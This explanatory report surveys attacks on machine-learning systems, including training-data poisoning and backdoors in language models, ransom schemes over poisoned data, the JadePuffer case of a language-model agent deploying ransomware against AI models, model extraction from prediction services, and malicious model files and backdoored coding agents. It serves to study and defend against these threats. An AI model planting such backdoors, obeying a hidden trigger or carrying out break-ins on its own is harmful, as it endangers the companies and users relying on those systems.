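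That attacker could set any feature to any value found in harmless programs. Real Windows programs are harder to alter, and the researchers' editing tool could reliably control only 17 features. With this limit and the same number of poisoned files, the detector still caught 56% of the marked malware under the most effective strategy. Marking also damaged some of the malware, so only 61% to 66% of the successfully marked samples kept their malicious behaviour. The more realistic attack is much weaker, but missing nearly half of the marked malware would still be a serious failure for a security product.

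The researchers reported the number of poisoned files as a percentage of the training set. If a company trains on 100 million files, 1% is a million files, which few attackers could supply unnoticed. The threat would be much greater if a fixed number of files were enough regardless of the training set's size.

### The 250-document study

Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, studied this question in language models. They trained models from scratch in four sizes, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each contained ordinary text,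 then a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

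The researchers suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the extra clean text they are trained on. Two other experiments pointed to the number of poisoned examples as the main factor. One planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The other poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so that a trigger made the model comply with requests it would otherwise have refused. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

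The 250-document backdoor only made the model produce gibberish when someone typed the trigger. It did not make the model reveal secrets, write unsafe code or obey harmful requests. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during initial training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that commercial models receive afterwards, or whether more complex behaviour would need more documents. They also put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would first have to get them past a developer's filters. The study is strong evidence that developers cannot rely on the volume of clean data to dilute an attack, but much weaker evidence on whether an outsider could plant a useful backdoor in a commercial chatbot.

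### Claimed real cases

The clearest reports of attempts to bias a model through its training data concern mail filters. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages to Gmail as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts to skew the filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. His account is good evidence that attackers tried to bias the filter, but he gave no figure for how much extra spam reached users.

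A 2020 case from VirusTotal is harder to interpret. McAfee researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had used a program to generate many variants of a single sample and uploaded them within a short time. Several antivirus products classified the variants as ransomware even though many of them did not run. MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists this as poisoning. The uploads probably put misleading files into training data. But nobody has publicly identified the uploader or the motive, and someone testing a tool could have uploaded the same files. There is no public evidence that any detector later missed real malware as a result.

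The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported on a test of ten chatbots using 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Some commentators concluded that the network had poisoned the chatbots' training data.

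A study by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later in 2025, found a much smaller effect. Four chatbots repeated false claims in 5% of answers and referred to the network's sites in 8%. Most of these references appeared in answers about narrow topics that few reliable sites covered. The two tests used different questions, which may explain much of the gap.

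Neither result shows that the network changed what a model had learned. Many chatbots search the web before answering, so they can repeat a page that was never in their training data. When an answer links to a Pravda article, a web search is the more likely explanation. To test for poisoning, researchers would have to turn off web search and, ideally, compare models trained with and without the network's pages.

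### Checking where data came from

Data provenance means keeping a record of who supplied each item, when, and whether anyone has changed it since. Carlini and colleagues proposed inexpensive measures. The publisher of an image list can include a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, so developers can reject images that someone has replaced. Wikipedia can make the timing of its snapshots harder to predict, or leave out very recent edits.

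A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since the publisher made the list, and it may have been malicious then. Strict checks also reject images that a website has merely resized. Developers could accept data only from suppliers they trust, but a malware detector trained that way would see too few of the harmless programs in use and might raise more false alarms. (Provenance records for the data also do nothing against someone who tampers with the finished model file.)

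Limiting how much data each supplier can contribute works well against the drift attack, whose success depends on the attacker's share of the data. Attackers can get around the limit by opening many accounts, unless the defender notices that the accounts belong together. The limit also offers little protection against attacks that need only 250 documents.

### Removing suspicious data

Defenders can also look for poisoned items before training. Nelson and colleagues tested each message's effect by training small filters with and without it and comparing their mistakes on other mail. The method identified every dictionary-attack message in the test and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the targeted attack because those messages affected only a future email, which was not in the comparison mail. Training extra models for every new item would also be slow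 for a large detector.

Severi and colleagues tried three methods of cleaning malware data. The best was an isolation forest, which looks for items that are easy to separate from the rest. The table shows its results on the tree-based detector when the attacker could change only 17 features.

| How the attacker chose the trigger | Marked malware caught before cleaning | Poisoned files removed, of 6,000 | Clean harmless files also removed | Marked malware caught after cleaning |
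|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the greatest effect | 56% | 6,000 | 11,480 | 99% |
| To resemble common harmless programs | 83% | 204 | 8,927 | 84% |

In this test, the attacker had to give up much of the attack's effect to escape cleaning. This trade-off may not hold for other file types. On PDF files, the same inconspicuous kind of trigger reduced detection of marked malware to 21% when 1.5% of the training data was poisoned. The isolation forest worked well only after the researchers had narrowed the data to the 32 most important features. Using all the features, it found about 1% of the poisoned Windows programs, 12.5% of the poisoned PDFs and none of the poisoned Android apps.

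### Training that tolerates bad data

Robust training methods limit how far a few unusual items can change the model. For example, the numbers 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a mean and a median of 12. If an attacker replaces the 14 with 1,000, the mean rises to 209.2 but the median is still 12. The attacker has to control about half of the data to move a median arbitrarily far.

Rubinstein and colleagues rebuilt their network detector on this principle, measuring variation with medians. They report that poisoning had little effect on the new version, and that it performed about as well as the original when nobody was attacking it.

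These methods assume that poisoned data is rare and unusual. The inconspicuous malware trigger breaks the assumption that it is unusual, because the trigger copies combinations already common among harmless programs. Backdoors in language models are also hard to stop this way, since the model only has to learn what to do after one phrase, and its behaviour on other text need not change.

Adjusting the model's threshold after an attack can also have drawbacks. When Nelson and colleagues let SpamBayes reset its thresholds to suit the poisoned data, it stopped labelling legitimate mail as spam but marked almost all actual spam as "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the inbox.

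Developers can try to remove a backdoor by training further on clean data. When Souly and colleagues did this with the language-switching backdoor, its success rate fell slowly, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to tell when the backdoor is gone.

Before releasing a retrained model, a developer can at least compare it with an earlier version on test data that outsiders cannot influence. This should catch sudden, indiscriminate damage. Gradual poisoning changes the model only slightly each week, so it may show up only in a comparison with a version several months old. Legitimate changes will also have accumulated over those months, and the developer has to work out which differences an attacker caused.

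## Extortion through poisoned data and encrypted models

An extortionist has to tell the victim about the attack, unlike a spammer who biases a mail filter and gains only as long as nobody notices. The criminal corrupts a company's training data, or claims to have done so, and demands money to identify the damaged records or to stop. The company may be unable to check the claim, because a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the data is clean. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) points out that a few hundred bad files easily escape detection in the huge and varied collections that train generative models.

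### No confirmed case

As of December 2026, there is no confirmed public case of anyone demanding money over poisoned training data. It is unclear who first proposed the idea. *Adversarial AI Attacks, Mitigations, and Defense Strategies* (Sotiropoulos, 2024), a handbook for security professionals, lists ransom among the reasons for poisoning a model, along with disruption and competitive sabotage.

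In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) counts ransomware groups among the likely poisoners but describes their goal as "silent advantage", such as making a fraud detector miss their transactions. Hershkovitz also writes that criminal groups now rent out access to poisoned datasets and models, but names no incident and relies on academic papers and online articles. None of the study's four main cases involves a ransom, and two are research demonstrations.

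NetDiligence's *Understanding Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), an interview with Jeff Chan of the security firm MOXFIVE, treats poisoning as preparation for other crimes. Chan describes criminals using 20 or 30 email accounts to mark malicious messages as safe in the weeks before a campaign. Once the messages get through, the criminals can commit fraud or install ransomware. Any ransom they then demand is for the encrypted files, and the victim may never learn about the poisoning.

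A group called LunaLock came closer to the scheme in September 2025. *LunaLock Ransomware threatens victims by feeding stolen data to AI models* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the group stole data from the website Artists&Clients, demanded $50,000 and threatened to have the stolen artwork used to train AI models. But the artwork was genuine, and the threat was aimed at the artists, not at anyone's model. Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, tries to corrupt models, but *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes it as a protest and mentions no demand for money.

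Victims who pay quietly leave no public record, so someone may have tried the scheme without outsiders hearing of it. But many ordinary ransomware cases become public even though those victims can also pay quietly, and poisoning has some disadvantages for an extortionist.

### Proof, bluffs and false remedies

A ransomware victim can tell that the attack is real because their files stop opening. The attacker can decrypt one file to prove that a working key exists, and a victim who pays and receives the key can easily check whether the files open again.

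An attacker who claims to have poisoned a dataset can prove it only by revealing something, such as a few poisoned records or the trigger of a backdoor. Without proof, the claim looks like a bluff, but the proof can help the victim trace the poisoned data. If the revealed records came from one supplier in one week, the victim can discard everything that supplier sent that week and may not need to pay.

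A criminal needs little more than an email to bluff, and published research such as the 250-document study has made the threat believable. But if many criminals bluff, victims will learn to ignore such threats, including the real ones.

Even if the attacker really did poison the data, buying a list of the damaged records and deleting them may not solve the problem. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, showed that a deletion can itself set off an attack. In that attack, the adversary plants poisoned records together with others that largely cancel their effect, then requests the removal of the second group. Retraining without that group activates the poison. An extortionist could sell the victim a list of the second group, labeled as the damaged records, and a victim who deleted them and retrained would make the model worse.

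Buying a backdoor's trigger carries a similar risk, because other triggers can still activate some backdoors after a defender has dealt with the known one (*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, 2026). In *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed an image-classifier backdoor that the attacker can largely remove by having the model's owner "unlearn" certain training images, which is closer to supplying a decryption key. An extortionist could sell that removal, but the victim would still have to trust that there was no second backdoor.

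### Whether unlearning removes the poison

Retraining from scratch on clean data removes the poison but can be expensive. Machine unlearning, which is meant to be cheaper, adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. Researchers developed it mainly to honour requests to delete personal data.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di et al., 2024) tests several practical unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. The researchers gave the methods every poisoned example, which a real victim would seldom have, and a fairly large computing budget, but no method removed the effects of all the kinds of poisoning tested. They concluded that unlearning currently offers limited benefit over retraining.

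*MUBox* (2025) also assumed that the model's owner had identified the poisoned data, and found that the success of unlearning varied greatly with the type of attack and its setting. When the number of mislabelled images to unlearn rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method no longer preserved the model's accuracy on ordinary test images.

If the victim knows only some of the poisoned examples, even retraining can fail, because the rest are still in the data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) manipulated 1% of the training data in most of their experiments and found that identifying 80% of the manipulated data was not enough. In a set of 50,000 images, that would leave 100 of the 500 manipulated images in place.

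The number of poisoned documents that remain can matter more than the percentage the victim finds. If an attacker inserted 1,000 into a language model's training text and the victim found 70%, the remaining 300 would still be more than Souly and colleagues needed to plant their backdoor.

Selective synaptic dampening, which weakens the parameters most involved in the unwanted behaviour, did better with partial knowledge. It removed a simple backdoor when Goel and colleagues had identified only 10% of the poisoned images, but it made the model noticeably less accurate and failed completely when the manipulation swapped labels between two classes. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, improved the method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Progress since then seems limited, as *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still describes existing methods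 as degrading rapidly once less than 80% of the bad data is known.

*Hard to Forget* (2021) describes how attackers can also use poisoned data to slow down unlearning, much as a denial-of-service attack ties up a server. This could help an extortionist, since a victim may be willing to pay more if repairing the model is more expensive.

### How much a victim should be willing to pay

A simple model illustrates how these difficulties affect a ransom. Its figures are invented, and the model does not come from a published source.

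Suppose that a company receives a threat and puts the chance that it is real, and will cause harm if nothing is done, at *q*. The harm would cost *L*. The company can live with the risk, at an expected cost of *qL*, or rebuild the model from clean data at a cost of *C*. Its best alternative to paying therefore costs

*m* = min(*qL*, *C*)

Suppose also that payment ends the threat with probability *s*, and that otherwise the company still faces *m*. Paying a ransom *P* then costs *P* + (1 − *s*)*m* on average, which is less than *m* only if *P* is below *s* × *m*.

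With *L* = $2,000,000 and *q* = 0.2, the expected loss is $400,000. Rebuilding costs $300,000, so *m*, the smaller of the two, is $300,000. If *s* is 0.5, the ransom is worth paying only up to $150,000.

| Situation | Expected loss, *qL* | Rebuilding cost, *C* | Most worth paying, at *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $400,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| Clean snapshot cuts the rebuilding cost | $400,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
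| Threat is probably a bluff (*q* = 0.02) | $40,000 | $300,000 | $20,000 |

A clean snapshot, a copy of the data and model saved before the attack, lowers the most the victim should pay from $150,000 to $20,000, however convincing the threat is. It also protects companies that could lose far more. If a hospital's model might harm patients, *L* could run to many millions, but the hospital can still rebuild for *C*, so it should pay no more than that.

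If the model is right, a bluffer doesn't need to be very convincing. Once *q* reaches 0.15, the expected loss equals the $300,000 rebuilding cost, and a higher *q* does not raise the ceiling. An attacker with solid proof could therefore demand no more than one the company thinks is 15% likely to be telling the truth.

The calculation so far assumes that the company can tell whether payment worked, which is reasonable for encrypted files but not for poisoning. If it cannot tell, a risk of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 remains after it pays, with an average loss of $200,000. This is less than the $300,000 cost of rebuilding, so the company would not rebuild. Paying therefore saves it only $300,000 − $200,000 = $100,000, and the ceiling on the ransom falls from $150,000 to $100,000.

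Incomplete cleaning works in the attacker's favour. If rebuilding removes the poison only half the time, it costs $300,000 plus half of the $400,000 expected loss, or $500,000 in all. Living with the risk is now the cheaper alternative, *m* rises to $400,000, and the original formula gives a ceiling of $200,000. (All these figures leave out legal limits on paying criminals, and the chance that a company known to pay will receive more threats.)

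### JadePuffer and ENCFORGE

In July 2026 an extortionist targeted AI models by encrypting them. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) is the main account of the attack. Clark directs threat research at Sysdig, which sells security products, including tools to detect attacks like this one.

JadePuffer is Sysdig's name for an attacker that uses a language model to carry out break-ins with little or no human direction. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* describes its earlier operation as the first documented ransomware campaign that a language model ran from start to finish. In that campaign, JadePuffer encrypted a database with a key it never stored. Paying the ransom would almost certainly not have recovered the data, so *s* was close to zero, but the victim could not have known that from the demand.

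Later that month JadePuffer returned to the same installation of Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications on language models. It got in through a flaw that lets outsiders run code without logging in. A fixed version was available, and the US government had listed the flaw in May 2025 as one that attackers were already exploiting.

This time JadePuffer brought ENCFORGE, a ransomware program that looks for about 180 file types, including model weights, training datasets and vector indices, which AI applications use to search documents by meaning. Operators can add more types, and the help text gives two model formats as examples. Clark takes this as evidence that the author designed ENCFORGE for AI systems. The program also looks for ordinary office documents.

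ENCFORGE encrypts files with a fresh key and then encrypts that key so that only the attacker can decrypt it. The ransom note tells the victim to make contact within seven days or lose the key for good. Many ransomware groups also steal data and threaten to publish it, but Clark found no code in ENCFORGE for sending files out, no sign of theft during the session and no leak site. A victim with good backups would therefore have had little reason to pay.

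The extent of the damage is less clear. JadePuffer's attempt to download ENCFORGE failed, and over the next five and a half minutes it wrote a series of scripts to get the program running another way. Clark describes the final script as complete but does not report the number of encrypted files, a victim, a ransom amount or a payment. Sysdig's evidence from the first campaign included the attacker's response to "planted" text, which suggests that at least part of the target may have been a decoy. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Launches Ransomware Attacks to Destroy AI Models*, an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, classes the harm as real, but the entry's text is AI-generated and cites no loss that Sysdig had not reported. The case is good evidence that someone has built ransomware for AI systems, but it reveals little about how much harm the ransomware has done.

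Sysdig estimates that rebuilding a typical company's fine-tuned model would cost $75,000 to $500,000 in computing and engineers' time. It published no detailed calculation, and it benefits if customers think the danger is great. The estimate covers several training runs, because developers usually have to experiment to get a good result. A victim who had kept the training data and final settings could skip most of those experiments and might pay much less.

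Sysdig's estimate is per model, and companies often keep several models on shared storage, where one run of ENCFORGE can encrypt them all. At that rate, rebuilding five models would cost between $375,000 and $2.5 million, before any savings from shared work. If the training data was on the same machine, the victim would have to reconstruct it first.

This attack involved no poisoning. ENCFORGE makes a model unreadable without changing what it has learned, so a victim who received a working key would get the same model back.

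### Copies that an intruder cannot change

A company can copy a model file like any other, and Clark recommends keeping offline or immutable snapshots of models. Clark also writes that encrypted models cannot simply be restored, but a company can restore one from a snapshot. It would still lose the work done since the last snapshot, which Infosecurity Magazine notes may amount to weeks or months of training and data preparation. More frequent snapshots reduce this loss.

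An offline copy has no connection to the network, so an intruder cannot reach it. Immutable storage stays connected but prevents files from being changed or deleted for a set period. Either is enough to recover from encryption if the copy is recent and the company has tested it.

Recovering from poisoning also requires older copies, because a backup preserves whatever was in the data. If an attacker began adding bad records in March and sent the ransom demand in June, a company that keeps snapshots for 30 days would have only poisoned ones. Keeping a few much older snapshots takes some storage but would let the company restore data from before the attack.

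Signing a snapshot makes later tampering detectable. The company computes a fingerprint of every file and signs the list with a secret key that it keeps away from the training system. An intruder who alters a file cannot produce a valid new signature. But a signature, like the hashes in a published image list, cannot show that the data was clean when it was signed.

Provenance records help with that, especially if the company also keeps each version of a dataset. Cloudflare's *What is AI data poisoning?* recommends a log of changes so that developers can trace an attacker's activity. With versioned data, the company can also remove poisoned records without identifying each one. If a dataset of 10 million records gained 50,000 after the last version the company trusts, the company can drop all 50,000 and retrain. It loses some good data but does not need to buy a list of the poisoned records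 from the attacker.

Hershkovitz wants such controls in place when people create datasets and models, not only when they deploy them, and advises organisations to assume that some poisoning will occur. That seems sensible because the remedies available after training have performed poorly.

### What insurers think

Insurers have published little about this kind of extortion. AM Best, a credit-rating agency for the insurance industry, has looked mainly at threats to the models insurers use to set prices, handle claims and detect fraud. *AM Best Warns of Emerging AI Threat to Insurance Data Integrity* (2025) reports no confirmed public case of model poisoning in insurance. It lists organised criminals, insiders and ideologically motivated people as possible attackers, and warns that ordinary security tools may miss an attack. Insurers buy much of their data from outside sources, such as credit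 bureaus and companies that track driving, which gives attackers more places to insert false records.

Chan's interview for NetDiligence, which studies cyber-insurance claims, presents poisoning as a common way to get fraudulent mail delivered but gives no figures. An insurer that wanted to cover ransoms for poisoned data would have no record of past losses to base a price on. It would also have to decide what counts as proof, since a customer who receives a threat may not be able to show that any data was poisoned.

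## How attackers get access: queries, copied models and the supply chain

JadePuffer reached its victim's models through an unpatched flaw in Langflow and did not need to know what the models had learned. Evasion and poisoning usually take more preparation. The researchers who evaded the Android detector DREBIN knew every weight in it, and a backdoor is useless until someone trains on the poisoned data or installs the altered model. An outsider can learn how a model works from its answers to repeated queries. Attackers can also get in through the supply chain, meaning the files, datasets, software and accounts the victim uses to build the model.

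### Recovering a model from its scores

Many prediction services return a score along with each verdict. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how much these scores give away. Their simplest target was logistic regression, a linear model that turns its weighted sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Rearranging this gives

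w·x + b = ln(p / (1 − p))

The attacker chooses the input x and the service returns p, so each query gives one linear equation whose unknowns are the d weights in w and the constant b. The attacker can solve for all of them with d + 1 independent queries, meaning that none of the equations follows from the others. Many different models would fit the answers from fewer queries.

A simple spam filter might look for only two words. A message with neither word gets a probability of 0.269, and ln(0.269 / 0.731) is −1, so b = −1. A message with only the first word gets 0.881, which converts to 2, so that word's weight is 2 − (−1) = 3. A message with only the second gets 0.119, which converts to −2, so its weight is −2 − (−1) = −1. After these three queries, the attacker can calculate the filter's output for any message without sending it.

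Tramèr and colleagues copied models of this type with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not on the amount of training data. At Google's prices at the time, an attack would have cost less than 10 cents.

Decision trees need a different method because their scores change in jumps. The researchers used each score to identify the branch an input had reached, then changed one feature at a time to find where the score changed. In tests on commercial services, they copied a tree hosted by BigML with 1,150 queries in about ten minutes, and an Amazon model with 650 queries in 70 seconds. They had trained both models themselves in their own accounts, and all their targets were tiny by current standards.

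### When the service returns only a label

Without scores, an attacker can search for the decision boundary directly. Given one input that the filter blocks and one that it passes, the attacker tests the point halfway between them, keeps the half that contains the boundary and repeats. Ten steps narrow the gap about a thousandfold. Lowd and Meek used such searches against spam filters, and Tramèr and colleagues later measured how many more queries an attacker needs without scores.

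| Target | Average queries with scores | Average queries with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, two classes | 41 | 2,050 |
| Linear model, several classes | 260 | 26,000 |
| Small neural network | 5,410 | 108,200 |

The network copied from labels matched the original on 98% to 99% of inputs, and the one copied from scores matched it on more than 99.9%. Training a surrogate can take fewer queries than searching for the exact boundary. The attacker trains the surrogate on the first answers, queries the original model at points where the surrogate's predictions are least certain, and retrains it. For two-class linear models, this gave over 99% agreement after an average of 827 queries.

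### Why a rough copy is often enough

An attacker who only wants to evade a detector can use a much worse copy of it. Tramèr and colleagues cite parallel work by Papernot and others, whose surrogate models agreed with the target only about 80% of the time, but produced adversarial examples that fooled it with high probability.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes such transfer to different models learning similar weights when they are trained for the same task. For example, an input that scores 2.0 on the linear model with weights 3 and 4 lies 0.4 from the boundary. If the attacker's surrogate has learned weights of 4 and 3, following its gradient lowers the real score by 4.8 per unit of distance instead of 5, so the attacker needs to move 0.417, only 4% farther. But if the surrogate had learned 4 and −3, following its gradient would not change the real score.

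Transfer therefore depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target, and training the surrogate on the target's outputs helps. MITRE ATLAS records a test of this approach on Kaspersky's cloud-based malware detector. The product extracted features on the user's computer before sending them to the cloud, so researchers could study the extractor and learn which features the hidden model used. They scanned a collection of files with the product, trained a surrogate on its verdicts and used the surrogate's gradients to disguise malware. Most of the disguised files evaded the real detector. By contrast, Wang and colleagues computed their traffic-sign patterns on public models, without any outputs from the cars, and nearly all the patterns failed.

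### The Proofpoint case

Security researchers Pearce and Landers (2019) applied these steps to a commercial mail filter. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, they published code for building what they called a "copy-cat model" of Proofpoint's mail-scoring system, and they presented the work at the DerbyCon security conference.

Proofpoint's Email Protection wrote its model's scores into the headers of the messages it processed. A sender does not normally see headers added at the receiving end, but if a message is addressed to someone who does not exist, a mail server behind the filter may bounce it back with those headers attached. These graded scores gave an attacker much more information than Graham-Cumming's hidden images, which showed only whether a test message had arrived.

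MITRE ATLAS describes the rest of the attack. The researchers sent many emails through the system and collected the scores. They chose one score, "mlxlogscore", that seemed to reflect the overall safety of a message and usually ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer mail. They then trained a neural network to predict it from the words in each message. From this copy, they learned which words raised the score, such as "calculation", and which lowered it, such as "unsub". They used this knowledge to write malicious emails that the real system scored favourably.

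MITRE listed the weakness in its public register of software vulnerabilities as *CVE-2019-20634*. In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint acknowledged that all versions of Email Protection were affected but rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. According to the company, the copied score was an interim value that the product did not use directly to block spam, and the engine behind it was not used to detect malware. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also ran a newer engine that adapted to each recipient.

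These limits are real, even though the company had an interest in playing the problem down. A favourable interim score does not guarantee delivery, and neither MITRE nor Proofpoint reports how many malicious messages reached an inbox. The case is strong evidence that outsiders can copy part of a commercial filter from leaked scores, but it is less convincing on whether the copy defeated the whole product.

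Proofpoint's main advice was to reject mail for nonexistent recipients before it could bounce. Customers could also remove the score header, which the company said would not make the product less effective. Both measures stop the scores from leaking but don't change the model, so a copy made earlier stays useful until the scoring changes.

### Copying language models, and limiting what queries reveal

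A large language model has too many parameters for an attacker to solve for them this way, but the attacker can collect the model's answers to many prompts and train a smaller model to imitate them. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six such attacks and ten defences.

**Rate limits** cap how many queries a user can make. At 100 queries a day, an attacker could copy Tramèr's two-class linear model within a day if the service returned scores, and in about three weeks if it returned only labels. Copying the neural network from labels alone would take about three years. An attacker with 20 accounts could cut that to 54 days, so a limit's effectiveness depends on how well the service can link accounts.

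For language models, the number of queries seems to matter less. Liu and colleagues ran each of four attacks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 prompts. With more prompts, the copy's accuracy on test questions stayed about the same in one attack, rose slightly in another and fell in two. A cap above 100 prompts might therefore do little to stop these attacks. But the copies started from a model that could already follow instructions, so much of their accuracy probably came from its earlier training. The experiment provides little evidence of how many answers an attacker would need to transfer a rare skill.

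**Coarser outputs** can make a model harder to copy. For linear models with several classes, Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding scores to four or five decimal places had no effect. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did much better than one using labels alone. Some decision trees became much harder to copy when scores were rounded to three or four places. For two-class linear models, removing scores altogether multiplied the number of queries needed by 50. Removing scores does not stop evasion, though, since the Android attack by McFadden and colleagues needed only verdicts.

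Defences against model copying have had mixed results. Two detectors that Liu and colleagues tested recognised an attack that generated its own follow-up questions, but could hardly distinguish natural-looking attack prompts from normal use. Altering the answers to make them less useful for training hurt some attacks and barely affected others. Hidden marks, meant to let an owner recognise a copy later, often did not appear in the copied model. However, trying to remove the marks may make the copy less accurate. Translating one set of marked answers into French and back before training cut the copy's accuracy from 58.1% to 48.6%.

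### Stealing the file instead

These limits don't matter to an attacker who takes the model file. MITRE ATLAS describes a red team, hired to test a company's security by attacking it, that entered the company's network with a valid account and took a model and its training data by conventional means. The team then prepared adversarial examples offline and used them successfully against the live service. In another case, researchers extracted models from Android apps on Google Play, which was possible because a company that puts a model in an app gives every user the file.

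In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins describes how IBM's X-Force Red team attacked clients' model-training systems to test their defences. The testers first got in through phishing or a carelessly published password. They sometimes found passwords for other systems in data scientists' notebooks, the documents in which data scientists write and run experiments. With those passwords they could reach the model registry, where a company keeps its finished models, and copy a model or replace it with a malicious one. Hawkins gives no success rate, but the account shows that an intruder may need only ordinary stolen credentials to attempt white-box evasion or poisoning.

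### Model files that run code

Many developers download models that others have trained, often from Hugging Face, the largest public hub. A common format for these files is pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can call almost any Python function. Whoever writes the file can therefore run commands on the computer of anyone who loads it.

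*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) examined 4,023 of the hub's most popular repositories and found that 59% of their 22,834 model files used formats it considered unsafe. That figure includes formats such as ONNX, for which the study's attack worked only if the victim could be persuaded to run an extra command. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a narrower count and found that, in March 2025, 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle file and 21% offered their models only in that format.

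Few of the files are malicious. Casey and colleagues watched what 12,973 models did when loaded and found that 14, about one in 930, were malicious. Nine opened a connection that gave a remote attacker control of the computer. The other five did little harm, such as printing "pwnd!", and may have been experiments. Kellas and colleagues cite another study in which the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year.

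Developers have several defences against such files:

- **Scanners** look for suspicious function calls. The hub's own scanner flagged only 38% of the files that Casey and colleagues classed as unsafe, largely because it did not cover formats other than pickle. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners.
- **Restricted loaders** allow only approved functions. PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning library, has made its restricted loader the default since late 2024. It could not load at least one model in 15.4% of the popular pickle-only repositories sampled, and some libraries turn it off to avoid such failures.
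- **Tailored loaders** work out which functions a given library's models need. PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, blocked all 84 malicious models in their test and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. An attacker could still try to misuse the functions it allows.
- **Safetensors**, a format released in 2022, stores only a model's numbers, so there are no instructions to run. It cannot save the model's architecture or the state of unfinished training, which is one reason that developers keep using pickle.

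On this evidence, safetensors is the best choice where it can be used. The restricted loader is a sensible fallback, as long as users don't turn it off whenever a model fails to load.

### Harmless files with harmful weights

A safe file format does not protect against a backdoor in the model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that a backdoored model contains no malicious code, only a learned response to its trigger. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports that one small round of fine-tuning per model was enough to plant the same backdoor in five open coding models. Some of the triggers AISLE studied are concepts, so defenders have no fixed phrase to search for. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes backdooring a capable agent model by editing fewer than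 ten neurons, without poisoned training data.

These backdoors become more dangerous when a model can act. A coding agent is a language model that writes software and can run commands on a developer's machine. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) reported that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead such agents to run an attacker's code. The attack enters during post-training, when developers adapt a general model to a task, often with data or checkpoints from someone else. The result can be the same as loading a malicious pickle file, but searching the model file for harmful instructions would find none.

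Backdoor detection is improving. AI News reports that a Microsoft scanner identified 36 of 41 language models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. In later work, Microsoft found that frontier agents could spot anomalous neuron edits. Both results concern backdoors that the researchers knew about, and an adaptive attacker would design new ones to avoid the scanner.

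### Why defenders need two kinds of check

Some attacks on AI developers have nothing to do with how models learn. MITRE ATLAS lists a malicious package called torchtriton, which had the same name as a component of PyTorch's test releases and stole files and settings from the computers that installed it. In November 2026, *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two tampered releases of a Microsoft package for building AI agents stole login credentials for cloud and software-development services as soon as Python started. "Poisoned" here means that someone added malicious code to the releases, not that a model was corrupted during training.

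| Attack | Where the harm lies | Checks that can catch it | Checks likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious pickle file | Instructions in the file | Scanners, restricted loaders | Tests of the model's accuracy |
| Tampered software package | Program code | Code review, malware scanning | Tests of the model's accuracy |
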